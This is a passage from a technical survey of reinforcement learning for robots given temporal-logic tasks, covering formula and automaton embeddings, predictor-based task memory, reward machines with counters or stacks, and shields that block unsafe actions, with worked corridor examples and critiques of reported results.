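Yalcinkaya and colleagues pretrained the embedding network in a game like LTL2Action's, then froze it while training the policy. In the letter grid, policies with a frozen network satisfied over 95% of tasks from the training family, while policies without pretraining barely learned. In one generalisation test, a policy trained only on sets of up to five one-step reach-avoid tasks still satisfied about 90% of tasks from the full family, which includes tasks with many stages.

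The 2024 method came with no guarantee. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy for automata given at run time is PAC-learnable. It also presents a way to learn provably correct embeddings, and training with these embeddings is guaranteed to yield an optimal policy across tasks. Such a PAC result has to limit the horizon, because Yang and colleagues showed that even "eventually reach the goal" is not learnable without a limit. One such limit is the discount in the 2024 formulation, under which every step may end the episode. An optimal policy can still fail if the environment makes some failures unavoidable or if a label is wrong, even when the embedding is correct.

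Random training tasks are useful only if the robot can complete a fair share of them. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) sampled reward machines and floor plans independently, so a task might require opening a red door in a building with no doors. Policies trained on these pairs solved almost no tasks. Their method, ATLAS, keeps the pairs on which the policy falls furthest short of the best return seen so far, and one variant edits these pairs to create new ones. The same kind of policy did far better when trained with ATLAS, so a poor zero-shot result may be due to the training tasks rather than the embedding.

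### Choosing a sequence of subgoals

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy on random reach-avoid tasks, each a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The policy receives a reward of 1 for finishing a sequence and −1 for hitting a label it should have avoided. Given a new formula, *DeepLTL* builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, lists the paths from the current state into a loop through an accepting state, and turns each path into a sequence of this kind.

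Training also produces a value function, which estimates how well the robot would do on a sequence from its current position. The program picks the sequence with the highest value. Suppose the robot must reach a green or a yellow zone and never touch a blue one. If blue lies between the robot and green, the yellow sequence should have the higher value. DeepLTL also handles patrols, because the sequences can loop.

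DeepLTL's success rate ranged from 86% to 100% across 16 complex finite-horizon tasks, compared with 7% to 100% for LTL2Action. It was also usually faster, taking about 303 steps to LTL2Action's 424 in one task with a simulated robot among coloured zones. Part of this speed comes from discounting every step, which Jackermeier and Abate accept may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula.

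The list of labels to avoid is another compromise. Avoiding every label that leaves the chosen path proved too restrictive, so the program lists only those that would lower the estimated value by at least a threshold λ. With λ = 0.1, it omits a label that lowers the value from 0.90 to 0.82. A label that makes acceptance impossible leaves no sequence to compare, so it should stay on the list. But if the value function is too optimistic, the program may omit a label from which the robot can recover only with difficulty.

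### Automaton states that carry their own formulas

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before the robot can move, which takes too long for large formulas. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a translation that attaches formulas to each automaton state. Its method, SemLTL, computes an embedding from these formulas alone and builds each state only when the robot reaches it.

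Each automaton state has two formulas. The main formula is the part of the specification that remains after progression. For a patrol such as G F a, this formula never changes, so a second formula tracks the current round. The second formula starts as F a, and each time it becomes true, the automaton records an accepting visit and resets the formula to F a.

The embedding includes a score called trueness, which is the share of true-false combinations that satisfy the formula after each temporal part is replaced with a variable. The corridor formula becomes x ∧ y, which is true for one combination in four, so it scores 0.25. The label {h} would reduce the score to 0, which marks a violation. The label {a} leaves F b ∧ G ¬h after simplification, which also scores 0.25. Trueness therefore would not change when the robot reaches the shelf, even though that is progress.

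Another feature measures, for each pair of propositions, how much the second will matter once the first has occurred. For the pair (a, b) it is 1, because every way of satisfying the rest of the specification after the shelf involves the bench. In a test with one-way conveyor belts, where the agent had to choose a room before picking up a parcel, SemLTL found the optimal policy with this feature but succeeded only half the time without it.

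Abate and colleagues compared the three methods on larger formulas, with 500 test episodes for each of five training runs. The success rates on tasks with a finite end included:

| Task family | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, small tasks | 9 states | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Letters, letters to avoid change | 233 | 0.57 | No action within 600 s | 0.99 |
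| Letters, one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 0.12 | No action within 600 s | 0.91 |
| Zones, small tasks | 9 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Zones, one colour to avoid throughout | 1,162 | 0.39 | No action within 600 s | 0.79 |

In both families with more than a thousand states, SemLTL built only about seven states per run. DeepLTL remains competitive wherever it finishes in time, so SemLTL's main advantage is scale. For endless tasks, the comparison counts visits to accepting states, which measures how much the robot patrolled but not how many runs ended in a violation.

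### Combining demonstrated behaviours at run time

These policies all learned by trial and error in simple simulations. Robot arms more often learn from demonstrations, which rarely cover every order in which someone might want the tasks done. Ten possible events can form 100,000 sequences of length five. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) trains both of its learned components without giving them a formula.

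The first component is a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into short action sequences like those in the demonstrations. The second predicts which propositions will hold the next time the label changes if the robot carries out a given sequence. It can recognise a reach toward a light switch before the light comes on, whereas the robustness of "the light is on" stays the same until the robot succeeds.

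At run time, an automaton tracks the task. The policy proposes several action sequences (32 in the navigation experiments), and the program scores each one by

Σ P(q′) · γᵈ,

where P(q′) is the predicted probability that the automaton moves to state q′, and d is the number of transitions from q′ to acceptance. States that can no longer accept count as zero. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, and the process repeats.

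This score can favour a risky action. Suppose the automaton is two transitions from acceptance and γ is 0.9. A hasty sequence makes progress with probability 0.95 and breaks a rule with probability 0.05, for a score of 0.855. A careful one makes progress with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the automaton where it is, for a score of 0.846. The robot would choose the hasty sequence, although it could repeat the careful one if the first attempt made no progress.

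In the experiments, the method did well on all three platforms:

- A simulated point robot learned from 10,000 demonstrations of driving to a single coloured region. It satisfied every tested formula in all of its 50 runs, including sequences of five regions and a repeating patrol.
- A simulated arm in the CALVIN benchmark, which has a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, learned from six hours of human play. It satisfied six composite instructions in 94.3% of runs on average.
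- A physical UR5e arm learned from 130 demonstrations of pouring from a box into one or two bowls. It completed three rounds of alternating between the bowls in all five trials.

Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. In the CALVIN tests, the predictor also received the simulator's exact state, while the policy worked from camera images.

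Rules introduced at run time needed an extra step. Zoellner and colleagues asked the CALVIN arm to avoid a region, hold a given angle or keep its gripper open during a task. Without the extra step, the arm completed the task and obeyed the rule in 14% of runs on average. When they used a learned model of the arm's movements to adjust each chosen action sequence and increase its predicted robustness, the average rose to 92.7%, though the rate for the angle rule was 82%.

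The controller looks only one event ahead, so Zoellner and colleagues do not claim that it will satisfy every formula. It also treats propositions as independent. If the robot is equally likely to pour into the left or the right bowl next, the program assigns a probability of 0.25 to pouring into both at once. This could rule out a good action if the formula forbids that combination.

### Temporal logic as the language of a robot model

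Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, replace the instruction with a temporal-logic formula. Their model, TL-VLA, encodes the formula as a graph that keeps the order of operators and the objects they refer to, then combines it with image features. The model first learns to connect formulas with actions from a mixture of robot data, then trains on individual benchmarks.

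The clearest test of formula following used a simulated Franka Panda arm and 128 formulas held out from training. Each model could generate up to 256 candidate movements, and an evaluator checked whether any of them satisfied the formula:

| Model | First candidate succeeds | Any of 256 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 4.17% | 36.98% |
| Temporal logic, no robot pretraining | 14.84% | 48.44% |
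| TL-VLA | 18.75% | 59.64% |

A robot without such an evaluator has to act on one candidate, and the first one fails more than 80% of the time. With 256 candidates, TL-VLA solved 87% of tasks with a fixed sequence but only 39% of tasks with several goals.

On CALVIN, TL-VLA completed all five tasks in a row in 62.3% of trials, compared with 48.6% for a model given natural language and no robot pretraining. When Liu and colleagues gave two models the same ordinary robot pretraining, the one with natural language reached 53.5% and the one with formulas 54.5%, so the logic itself does not explain the gain. CALVIN also presents one task at a time, so it does not test whether a model can follow a long formula.

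TL-VLA receives the same formula throughout a task and has no automaton or progression to track what the robot has finished, so it has to infer progress from the current images. This can work when bowls have visibly changed places. In cell 2 of the corridor, however, the view would be the same before and after the robot collected the part unless the camera could see the part. TL-VLA completed 65% of trials on a benchmark of multi-stage tasks, compared with 45% for the natural-language model. All the results come from simulation, and Liu and colleagues trained each policy only once.

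### When a policy ignores part of the formula

A policy given a correct formula may still not follow all of it. On the finite tasks in the SemLTL comparison, SemLTL and LTL2Action tracked the same remaining formula but embedded it differently. When the task included one letter to avoid throughout, one method succeeded 91% of the time and the other 12%.

A policy can also have a high average success rate while ignoring a safety rule. If the rule changes the best route in only one test run out of 50, a policy that ignores it can still succeed 98% of the time, which would match the best results in the table. In the corridor, the shortest delivery route never enters the work area, so a policy that ignores G ¬h would succeed on every run.

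Embeddings that place similar tasks close together can add to the problem. Yalcinkaya and colleagues found that an automaton's embedding changed little after a single transition, which they regard as a sign of robustness. But in the corridor, the single transition from *nothing collected* to *collected* reverses the correct direction in cell 2, so the policy has to respond strongly to what may be a small change in its input.

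To check a rule, an engineer can place the work area across the shortest route and run the robot with and without G ¬h in the formula. If the robot takes the same route both times, either the embedding doesn't encode the rule or the policy doesn't follow it. If the robot goes around the area when the rule is included, 300 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule less than about 1% of the time. That result applies only to one formula in one kind of layout, and LTL2Action's largest task family contains more than 10³⁹ formulas.

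If the labels are correct, a monitoring program can still detect a policy that doesn't follow G ¬h, but only after the robot has entered the work area.

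## Learning the task state without an automaton

Policies that read an embedded formula can take on new tasks, but most of them still depend on a program that reads labels at every step and updates the formula or automaton. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace that program with a neural network. The network reads the robot's observations and actions so far and predicts whether the robot will satisfy the specification. The policy then receives the network's internal features instead of a task state. The idea is that the network can't reliably predict whether the robot will deliver a part without tracking, in some form, whether the robot has collected it.

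### Predictions in place of memory

This approach goes back to *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002), which proposed predictive state representations (PSRs) for systems whose state is only partly observable. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A PSR is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test. An agent that knows these few predictions needs no other record of the past.

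*Learning Predictive State Representations*, a 2003 paper by Singh, Littman and colleagues, published the first algorithm for learning PSRs and includes a small example. A system has a left and a right state. Action *l* moves it to the left state, *r* moves it to the right state, and *u* leaves it where it is. The observation is 1 if the state changes and 0 otherwise. After a long run of *u*, a window of recent steps does not reveal the state. But the test "take *l*, observe 1" has a prediction of 1 in the right state and 0 in the left, so the prediction identifies the state however long ago the last change was. In 100 runs, the learned PSR's squared prediction error never exceeded 0.0001. Models that remembered the last one, two or three steps had errors of 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0312.

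Littman and colleagues proved that a predictive state representation (PSR) needs at most n tests to model a system with n hidden states. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) showed that a finite PSR can also model some systems that no model with a finite number of hidden states can.

Brozovich and colleagues say that PSRs require carefully handcrafted tests, which is fairly accurate for the early work. The search procedure of Littman and colleagues needs a known model of the system, and the 2003 algorithm learns predictions only for tests that someone supplies. But in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon chose a large, varied pool of tests and let their algorithm find useful combinations. They learned a PSR from the recorded actions and camera observations of a simulated mobile robot, then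 used it to plan a near-optimal policy.

More importantly, Actor-Predictor predicts whether the robot will satisfy the specification, while the original PSRs predict observations and leave out rewards. In the corridor, satisfying the specification depends on whether the robot has the part. A PSR built from cell numbers would not record this, because the robot's future cells depend only on its present cell and its moves.

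### Training the two networks

At step k, the predictor reads the history τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₖ) and computes a vector of features φ(τ). Its last layer turns the features into a probability,

q(τ) = σ(w · φ(τ)),

where w is a list of learned weights and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main version of the predictor is a Mamba network, a sequence model that updates a hidden state of fixed size at every step, so a long history costs no more per step than a short one.

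The training labels come from finished runs. A program picks random moments in each run and checks whether the robot satisfied the specification at some later step. If it did, the label y is 1, and otherwise 0. Training minimises the average of

−[y · ln q + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)].

A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the robot succeeds and 1.61 if it fails.

The policy, or actor, is a small network that receives the current observation and φ(τ). Brozovich and colleagues train it with GRPO, a method developed for language models that judges each run against the others in its batch. A run with total reward R gets the raw score exp(βR). The program subtracts the batch's average score and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is the run's advantage A. For each action in the run, training then increases

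min(ρA, clip(ρ)A),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Actions from good runs become more likely and actions from bad runs less likely, and the clipping removes the incentive to change any probability by much more than 20% at once.

The exponential score comes from an older method, reward-weighted regression. Its effect is easiest to see in a batch of 100 runs in which one run did better than the rest:

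| Reward | Runs | Advantage with β = 1 | Advantage with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | −0.91 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.38 | 9.95 |

With β = 1, most of the positive weight goes to the 50 mediocre runs. With β = 10, training reinforces only the best run, which helps the robot abandon a mediocre solution.

The same weighting also favours gambles. With β = 10, a plan that has more than about a one in 22,000 chance of earning 2, and otherwise earns 0, scores higher on average than a plan that always earns 1. If losing means entering a forbidden area with a reward of 0, the weighting does little to discourage the gamble.

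In each round of training, the robot collects new runs, the actor learns from them while the predictor stays fixed, and then the predictor learns from the same runs. A better policy changes the probabilities that the predictor has to estimate, and a new predictor changes the features that the actor has learned to use. Neither network can learn much until some run succeeds by chance, because until then every label is 0 and every run has the same score.

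### When a probability identifies the task state

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features can stand in for the task state under certain assumptions. Let p(s, b) be the probability that the robot later reaches an accepting state, given environment state s, task state b and the policy that produced the training runs. The assumptions are:

- A deterministic automaton, unknown to the robot, describes the task, and a run succeeds if the automaton reaches an accepting state at some step.
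- The predictor is accurate: |q(τ) − p(s, b)| ≤ ε for every history τ that ends in s and b.
- Different task states have clearly different chances of success: |p(s, b) − p(s, b′)| > 4ε for every s whenever b ≠ b′.

The lemma concerns two histories τ and τ′ that end in the same environment state s. They have the same task state if and only if

|q(τ) − q(τ′)| ≤ 2ε.

To prove it, suppose first that both histories have task state b. Both predictions are then within ε of the same number p(s, b), so they are within 2ε of each other. For the other direction, suppose that the predictions are within 2ε of each other, and call the task states b and b′. By the triangle inequality,

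|p(s, b) − p(s, b′)| ≤ |p(s, b) − q(τ)| + |q(τ) − q(τ′)| + |q(τ′) − p(s, b′)| ≤ ε + 2ε + ε = 4ε.

Two different task states would have to be more than 4ε apart, so b and b′ are the same.

A policy based on the current environment state and the features can therefore achieve as much reward as the best policy with access to the whole history. Such a policy computes the task state from the features and then acts as an optimal policy on product states would. The theorem guarantees that this policy exists, but not that training will find it.

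The assumptions hold for a corridor robot that goes left or right with equal probability, turns back at the bench if it has no part, and has unlimited time. With the part, it reaches the bench before the work area with probability 0.8 from cell 1, 0.6 from cell 2 and 0.4 from cell 3. Without the part, it has to reach the shelf first, and its probability from there is 0.2. The smallest gap between the probabilities with and without the part is 0.2, in cell 3, so the lemma applies if the predictor's error is below 0.05.

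Once the robot has learned the task, it always delivers, so the probability of delivery is 1 with or without the part, and successful training has removed the gap. The theory rules this out by assuming an "informative" policy that keeps the probabilities apart, but the algorithm trains the predictor on runs from the current policy.

Symmetric tasks can violate the assumption even when the robot often fails. Suppose the robot must visit A at the left end of a corridor and B at the right end, in either order. From the middle, it should go right if it has visited only A and left if it has visited only B. If it is equally good at both trips, its probability of success is the same in both cases, so it cannot choose a direction from that probability alone. A PSR could use a second test to distinguish the cases, but the lemma relies on a single probability.

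That number can also distinguish only so many task states. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if they have to be more than 4ε apart, an error of ε = 0.01 allows at most 25 task states for each environment state. For 137 task states, ε would have to be below 0.0019.

Time limits cause a different problem. In the proof, the chance of success depends only on s and b, but in training the labels stop at the end of the episode. A robot in cell 2 with the part needs two moves to deliver it, so it can succeed with ten moves left but not with one, although its task state is the same. Including the remaining time in s would fix the proof.

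The method can still work when the assumptions fail, because the actor receives the whole feature vector and not just the probability of success, and two histories with the same probability can have different features. When the assumptions fail, evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

### A quadruped among landmarks

The main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator. The robot had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to yellow at some point after any visit to orange, never enter red, and never come within 0.75 m of a second robot that circled the red landmark. It made five decisions per second over 135 seconds and received a reward of 1 each time it completed a round. Over five random seeds, the average rewards were:

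| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.0905 ± 0.0027 |
| CyclER | 0.0724 ± 0.0216 |
| LCER | 0.0566 ± 0.0328 |

CyclER and LCER, the experience-replay methods for patrol tasks, received the true automaton state. Actor-Predictor had to learn its own task state and converged more slowly, but finished with the highest average and the most consistent results. Its lead in the averages is uncertain, though. If the ± figures are standard deviations over seeds, Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives p-values of about 0.13 against CyclER and 0.08 against LCER.

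The paper does not state the unit of these averages. If they are per episode, the robot completed a round in fewer than one episode in ten. If they are per decision, it completed one about every 2.2 seconds.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the learned task state. The two baselines used a different learning algorithm, PPO with a value network, and did not weight rewards exponentially. Training the Actor-Predictor's actor with the true automaton state as input would have separated these effects.

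### Counting errands

A specification is non-regular if no finite automaton can recognise it. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with m states must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and m, so it cannot require a different number of b's in each case.

Brozovich and colleagues turned this into a task on a 10 × 10 grid. Errand a means visiting the blue cell and then the yellow one, and errand b means visiting the purple cell and then the yellow one. The robot must do all its a errands before its b errands, do the same number of each, and avoid a red cell. Its reward is n, the number of times it does each errand. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five seeds and only n = 1 in the fifth, averaging 7.37 ± 3.56. CyclER reached 2.0 with a 137-state automaton that counts up to 15.

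The episodes were too short to require unlimited counting. Each errand takes at least 18 moves, so a 400-step episode allows at most 22 errands, or n = 11. An automaton with 79 states can count that far. The experiment shows that the network can learn to count to nine without an automaton, which is useful, but Brozovich and colleagues report no tests on episodes longer than those in training.

Machines with extra memory can also specify such tasks. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to a reward machine, which would otherwise need a separate state for every combination of subtask and count. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack. For aⁿbⁿ, the machine can put a symbol on the stack for every a and remove one for every b, so the number of possible stacks grows only linearly with episode length.

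The number of possible stack contents can also become unmanageable. In one task, an agent finds a treasure in a maze and has to retrace its route to the exit. With four directions, there are more than a trillion possible routes of up to 20 moves. But the agent only needs to know the top symbol on the stack, which is the latest move it has not yet reversed. Agents that saw only this symbol learned the task in mazes of up to 20 × 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5 × 5 maze.

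Varricchione and colleagues also tested their agents on longer tasks than those used in training. The hierarchical agents trained with four deliveries per episode and then completed eight. A pushdown reward machine would have been a natural comparison for Actor-Predictor on aⁿbⁿ, since it can represent the task for any n.

### Recurrent policies as task memory

A recurrent network can also serve as memory inside the policy itself, with no predictor. It then has to learn what to remember from rewards alone, whereas Actor-Predictor's memory also learns from the success and failure labels. Brozovich and colleagues included two such policies in the grid experiment, both with Mamba networks. The results with different reward weighting were:

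| Method | Reward weighting | Average reward on aⁿbⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | β = 10 | 7.37 ± 3.56 |
| Actor-Predictor | β = 1 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Recurrent policy, GRPO | None | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Recurrent policy, PPO | None | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Recurrent policy, GRPO | β = 10 | Not reported |

With β = 1, Actor-Predictor did no better than the recurrent GRPO policy, so the good result required strong weighting. The experiment does not show whether the predictor was also necessary, because it did not test a recurrent GRPO policy with β = 10. There was also no recurrent baseline on the quadruped.

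The type of network greatly affected the reward on the grid. The average reward was 0.17 ± 0.02 with a Transformer as the predictor and 0.20 ± 0.44 with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. On a quadruped task with a fixed order of landmarks, Mamba and the LSTM were nearly equal, at 0.0464 and 0.0458, and the Transformer reached 0.0373 with a large spread.

Explicit task memory has had a clearer advantage in other experiments. In a task by Varricchione and colleagues, an agent touched eight numbered balls and then had to touch the "odd" or "even" balls in reverse order. On the larger of two maps, an agent with a pushdown reward machine learned to do this consistently, while a policy with an LSTM did not improve. The machine made the second half easy because the top of the stack always indicated the next ball. The LSTM policies in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* also fell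 behind when the formula included a 30-step deadline.

Recurrent policies can look worse than they are if nobody tunes them. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that a recurrent policy with carefully chosen architecture and settings beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 partially observable environments. Brozovich and colleagues tuned several settings for all the methods they tested, but tuned β only for their own method.

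### Reading the task state from the network

To check what the predictor's hidden state encodes, Brozovich and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the true automaton state from it. They used 2,048 runs and held out 20% for testing. The classifier was right 99.63% of the time on the quadruped task with the second robot, 99.55% on the task with a fixed order of landmarks, and 94.12 ± 10.30% on the grid. At 99.63%, it would be wrong at two or three of the 675 decisions in an episode.

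This is good evidence that the network keeps track of the task, but it does not test the lemma. The hidden state contains many numbers and may hold far more than the single probability the proof relies on. A direct test would measure the predictor's error and the gaps between success probabilities, but the paper reports neither. It also does not compare the network with an untrained one, which may retain some of the recent past just by processing it.

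In a transfer test, the team froze a predictor trained on the task with a fixed order of landmarks and trained a new actor on a different task. The new task was to keep visiting blue and purple while avoiding red and a second robot, which had been absent from the predictor's training. The average reward was 0.0980 ± 0.0078, compared with 0.1080 ± 0.0094 when both networks learned from scratch. Freezing the predictor also reduced peak memory by 3.48 GB.

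The new task was a fairly easy test of the transferred features, because red, blue and purple had not moved and the actor could see the second robot directly. The task may not even require memory. The robot observes where the landmarks are relative to itself, so it could keep driving the same loop past blue and purple indefinitely without remembering which one it visited last. A comparison with a policy that had no memory would have shown how much the transferred features contributed.

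Another variant had three prediction outputs, one for the full specification and one for each of its two parts, the visits and the rule about red. It earned the same reward as the version with a single output, 0.0466. Brozovich and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can break specifications into parts, but the equal scores show only that the extra outputs didn't lower the reward.

### What people still supply

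Actor-Predictor removes the automaton from the policy's input, but an engineer still has to define the propositions and write a program that evaluates finished runs. In the quadruped task, this includes defining what counts as entering a landmark and setting the collision distance at 0.75 m. The program also has to detect when a round is complete so that it can give the reward and start the next one.

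The engineer also chooses the observations. The quadruped received the relative positions of the landmarks and the other robot instead of camera images. The policy chose only among target speeds and turning rates, and a fixed low-level controller moved the legs. The networks never receive the formula, so a new specification requires at least a new actor and usually a new predictor. Embeddings of formulas or automata can avoid this retraining.

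In return, the robot needs no labels after training, so a false "at the shelf" label can't advance its task state. But the network's memory can still be wrong, and its features are harder to inspect than an automaton state called *collected*. A program that monitors the robot for violations would still need labels.

### Violations hidden in the average

The Actor-Predictor results don't report violations separately from reward, and average reward can hide violations, as it can with Prob-IRM. The quadruped's specification forbids collisions and entering red, but the paper doesn't give the number of collisions, the number of entries into red, or the share of runs that obeyed every rule. Under the theory's first assumption, a run that reaches an accepting state and later breaks a rule still counts as a success.

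The satisfaction rates in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* avoid this problem. For Actor-Predictor, the number of collisions per hour would matter most, especially because the exponential weighting can favour risky behaviour.

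## Preventing unsafe actions during training and operation

A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying its formula may still break a safety rule to get its task done. Suppose the corridor robot must deliver a part within 20 steps and stay out of the work area. A fast policy succeeds on 95% of runs and enters the work area on the other 5%. A slow policy never enters the work area but delivers late on 10% of runs. The fast policy is more likely to satisfy the formula, because a late delivery makes the formula false just as a collision with a person does. Once the robot has missed its deadline, the formula is already false, so the robot gains nothing by staying out of the work area.

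### Separating the safety rule from the task

To enforce a safety rule on its own, an engineer needs an automaton for that rule. For G ¬h, the two-state automaton mentioned earlier is enough. If the engineer has only an automaton for the whole task, a program can search it for trap states, from which no path leads to an accepting state. In the original corridor automaton, *violated* is the only trap. Adding a deadline creates another, because a robot that misses it can no longer succeed. The engineer then has to decide which traps are dangerous and which only mean that the robot is late.

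### Blocking every move that might lead to a violation

A shield uses the safety automaton and a model of the robot to block actions that could make a violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to robots that learn. Its model is an abstract finite automaton that allows for everything the environment might do after each action.

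A program combines the two automata and starts with the set of all combined states in which no violation has happened. It deletes any state from which every available action might lead out of the set. A deletion can leave another state without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of it.

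"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a tank that must always hold less than 100 litres of water. Once the inflow valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in each second. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the level could reach 101 litres before the valve may close. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut whenever the level is above 93 litres.

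Now suppose that the corridor robot overshoots by one cell on each move with probability 0.1, and that a wall behind the bench stops it from overshooting past the bench. Moving left is safe in every cell, so the winning region is cells 0 to 4. The shield blocks a move to the right from cell 3 because it might end in the work area. The robot can then reach the shelf in cell 4 only by overshooting from cell 2, which takes ten attempts on average. After each failed attempt, returning from cell 3 to cell 2 takes 1.1 moves on average. The whole trip from cell 2 to the shelf therefore takes 20 moves on average. Without the shield, a robot that drives straight there needs about two moves but enters the work area 9% of the time.

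This kind of shield blocks moves based on which outcomes are possible, regardless of how likely they are. If the robot overshot only once in a million moves, the shield would still block the same move, and the robot would need a million attempts on average to reach the shelf, because it could get there only by overshooting. If the real robot never overshot, it would never reach the shelf.

An engineer can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the learner can record either a penalty for the rejected action or the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield must stay active after training.

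Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and prevents every violation, as long as the abstraction is correct. If the corridor robot can sometimes slide three cells, it can get from cell 2 into the work area on a move the shield allows. The construction also counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the robot, so the shield allows every action from then on. An engineer should therefore have the robot stop as soon as it does something the abstraction rules out.

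### Allowing a stated risk

A probabilistic shield permits some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate the risk of each action as the probability of a later violation if the robot takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield allows an action if

δ · risk(action) ≤ risk(safest action).

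With δ = 0.5, the robot may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. This suits a taxi in traffic, where every action carries some risk. But in cell 3 of the corridor, moving left carries no risk, so for any δ above zero the shield blocks every action that carries some, including the direct move right. An engineer can instead limit the difference between an action's risk and that of the safest action. With a limit of 0.1, the robot may move right from cell 3 but not from cell 4, where the move would certainly take it into the work area.

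Limiting each action does not limit the total risk. The robot enters the work area on about 9% of its direct trips to the shelf, so the chance of at least one entry over ten such trips is about 61%, even though every move stays within the limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always enforce a limit on the total risk without interfering with some policies that respect it. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a disastrous one. The probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5, so a policy can choose the disastrous action in one state but not in both. When the agent arrives in one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. Blocking the disastrous action may interfere with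 an acceptable policy, but allowing it in both states lets an unsafe policy exceed the limit.

Their online shield enforces the limit and accepts some interference. It begins by allowing only the safest actions and records what the agent tries to do. After each episode, it adds a recorded choice to the allowed ones if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The experiments included a slippery corridor with a pit and a power management task. For agents trained without regard to safety, the probabilities of reaching a bad state and the shares of actions allowed were:

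| | Corridor, 10% limit: bad state | Corridor: allowed | Power, 5% limit: bad state | Power: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 12.5% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Absolute shield | 0% | 2% | 0% | 77% |
| Limit on each action's extra risk | 0% | 2% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Online shield | 10.0% | 20% | 4.7% | 84% |

The limit on individual actions was as strict as an absolute shield in the corridor and had no effect in the power task. The online shield used nearly all the permitted risk and allowed more actions than the absolute shield.

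A probabilistic shield needs the probability of every outcome, which is harder to obtain than a list of possible outcomes. Jansen and colleagues estimate the behaviour of other agents from observations and leave rewards out of the model, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model in their experiments. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to models with uncertain probabilities, which would help an engineer who knows only that the robot overshoots on 5% to 15% of moves.

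### Learning which actions are safe

Even without a model, a robot can learn to estimate which actions are safe. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses the task automaton to determine the robot's current goal and constraint. For each task state, a program derives the constraint by negating the conditions on transitions into traps. The remaining transitions out of that state give the goals.

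If the corridor robot must also stay away from the bench until it has been to the shelf (¬b U a), the result is:

| Task state | Goal | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| *Nothing collected* | Shelf | Stay out of the work area and away from the bench |
| *Collected* | Bench | Stay out of the work area |

The method, ACQL, learns two values for every action. The first is the expected return. To learn it from failures, the program uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels old runs as if the place the robot reached had been its goal. The second, a safety value, estimates the lowest robustness of the constraint from then on. The robot considers only actions whose safety value is above a limit, normally 0, and picks the one with the highest expected return.

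Training moves the safety value toward

γ_c · min(c, next safety value) + (1 − γ_c) · c,

where c is the constraint's robustness now. Suppose the robot has a margin of 0.8 but is moving too fast to stop, so the next safety value is −0.3. With γ_c = 0.5 the target is 0.25, and the action looks safe. With γ_c = 1 the target is −0.3. The program therefore raises γ_c toward 1 during training.

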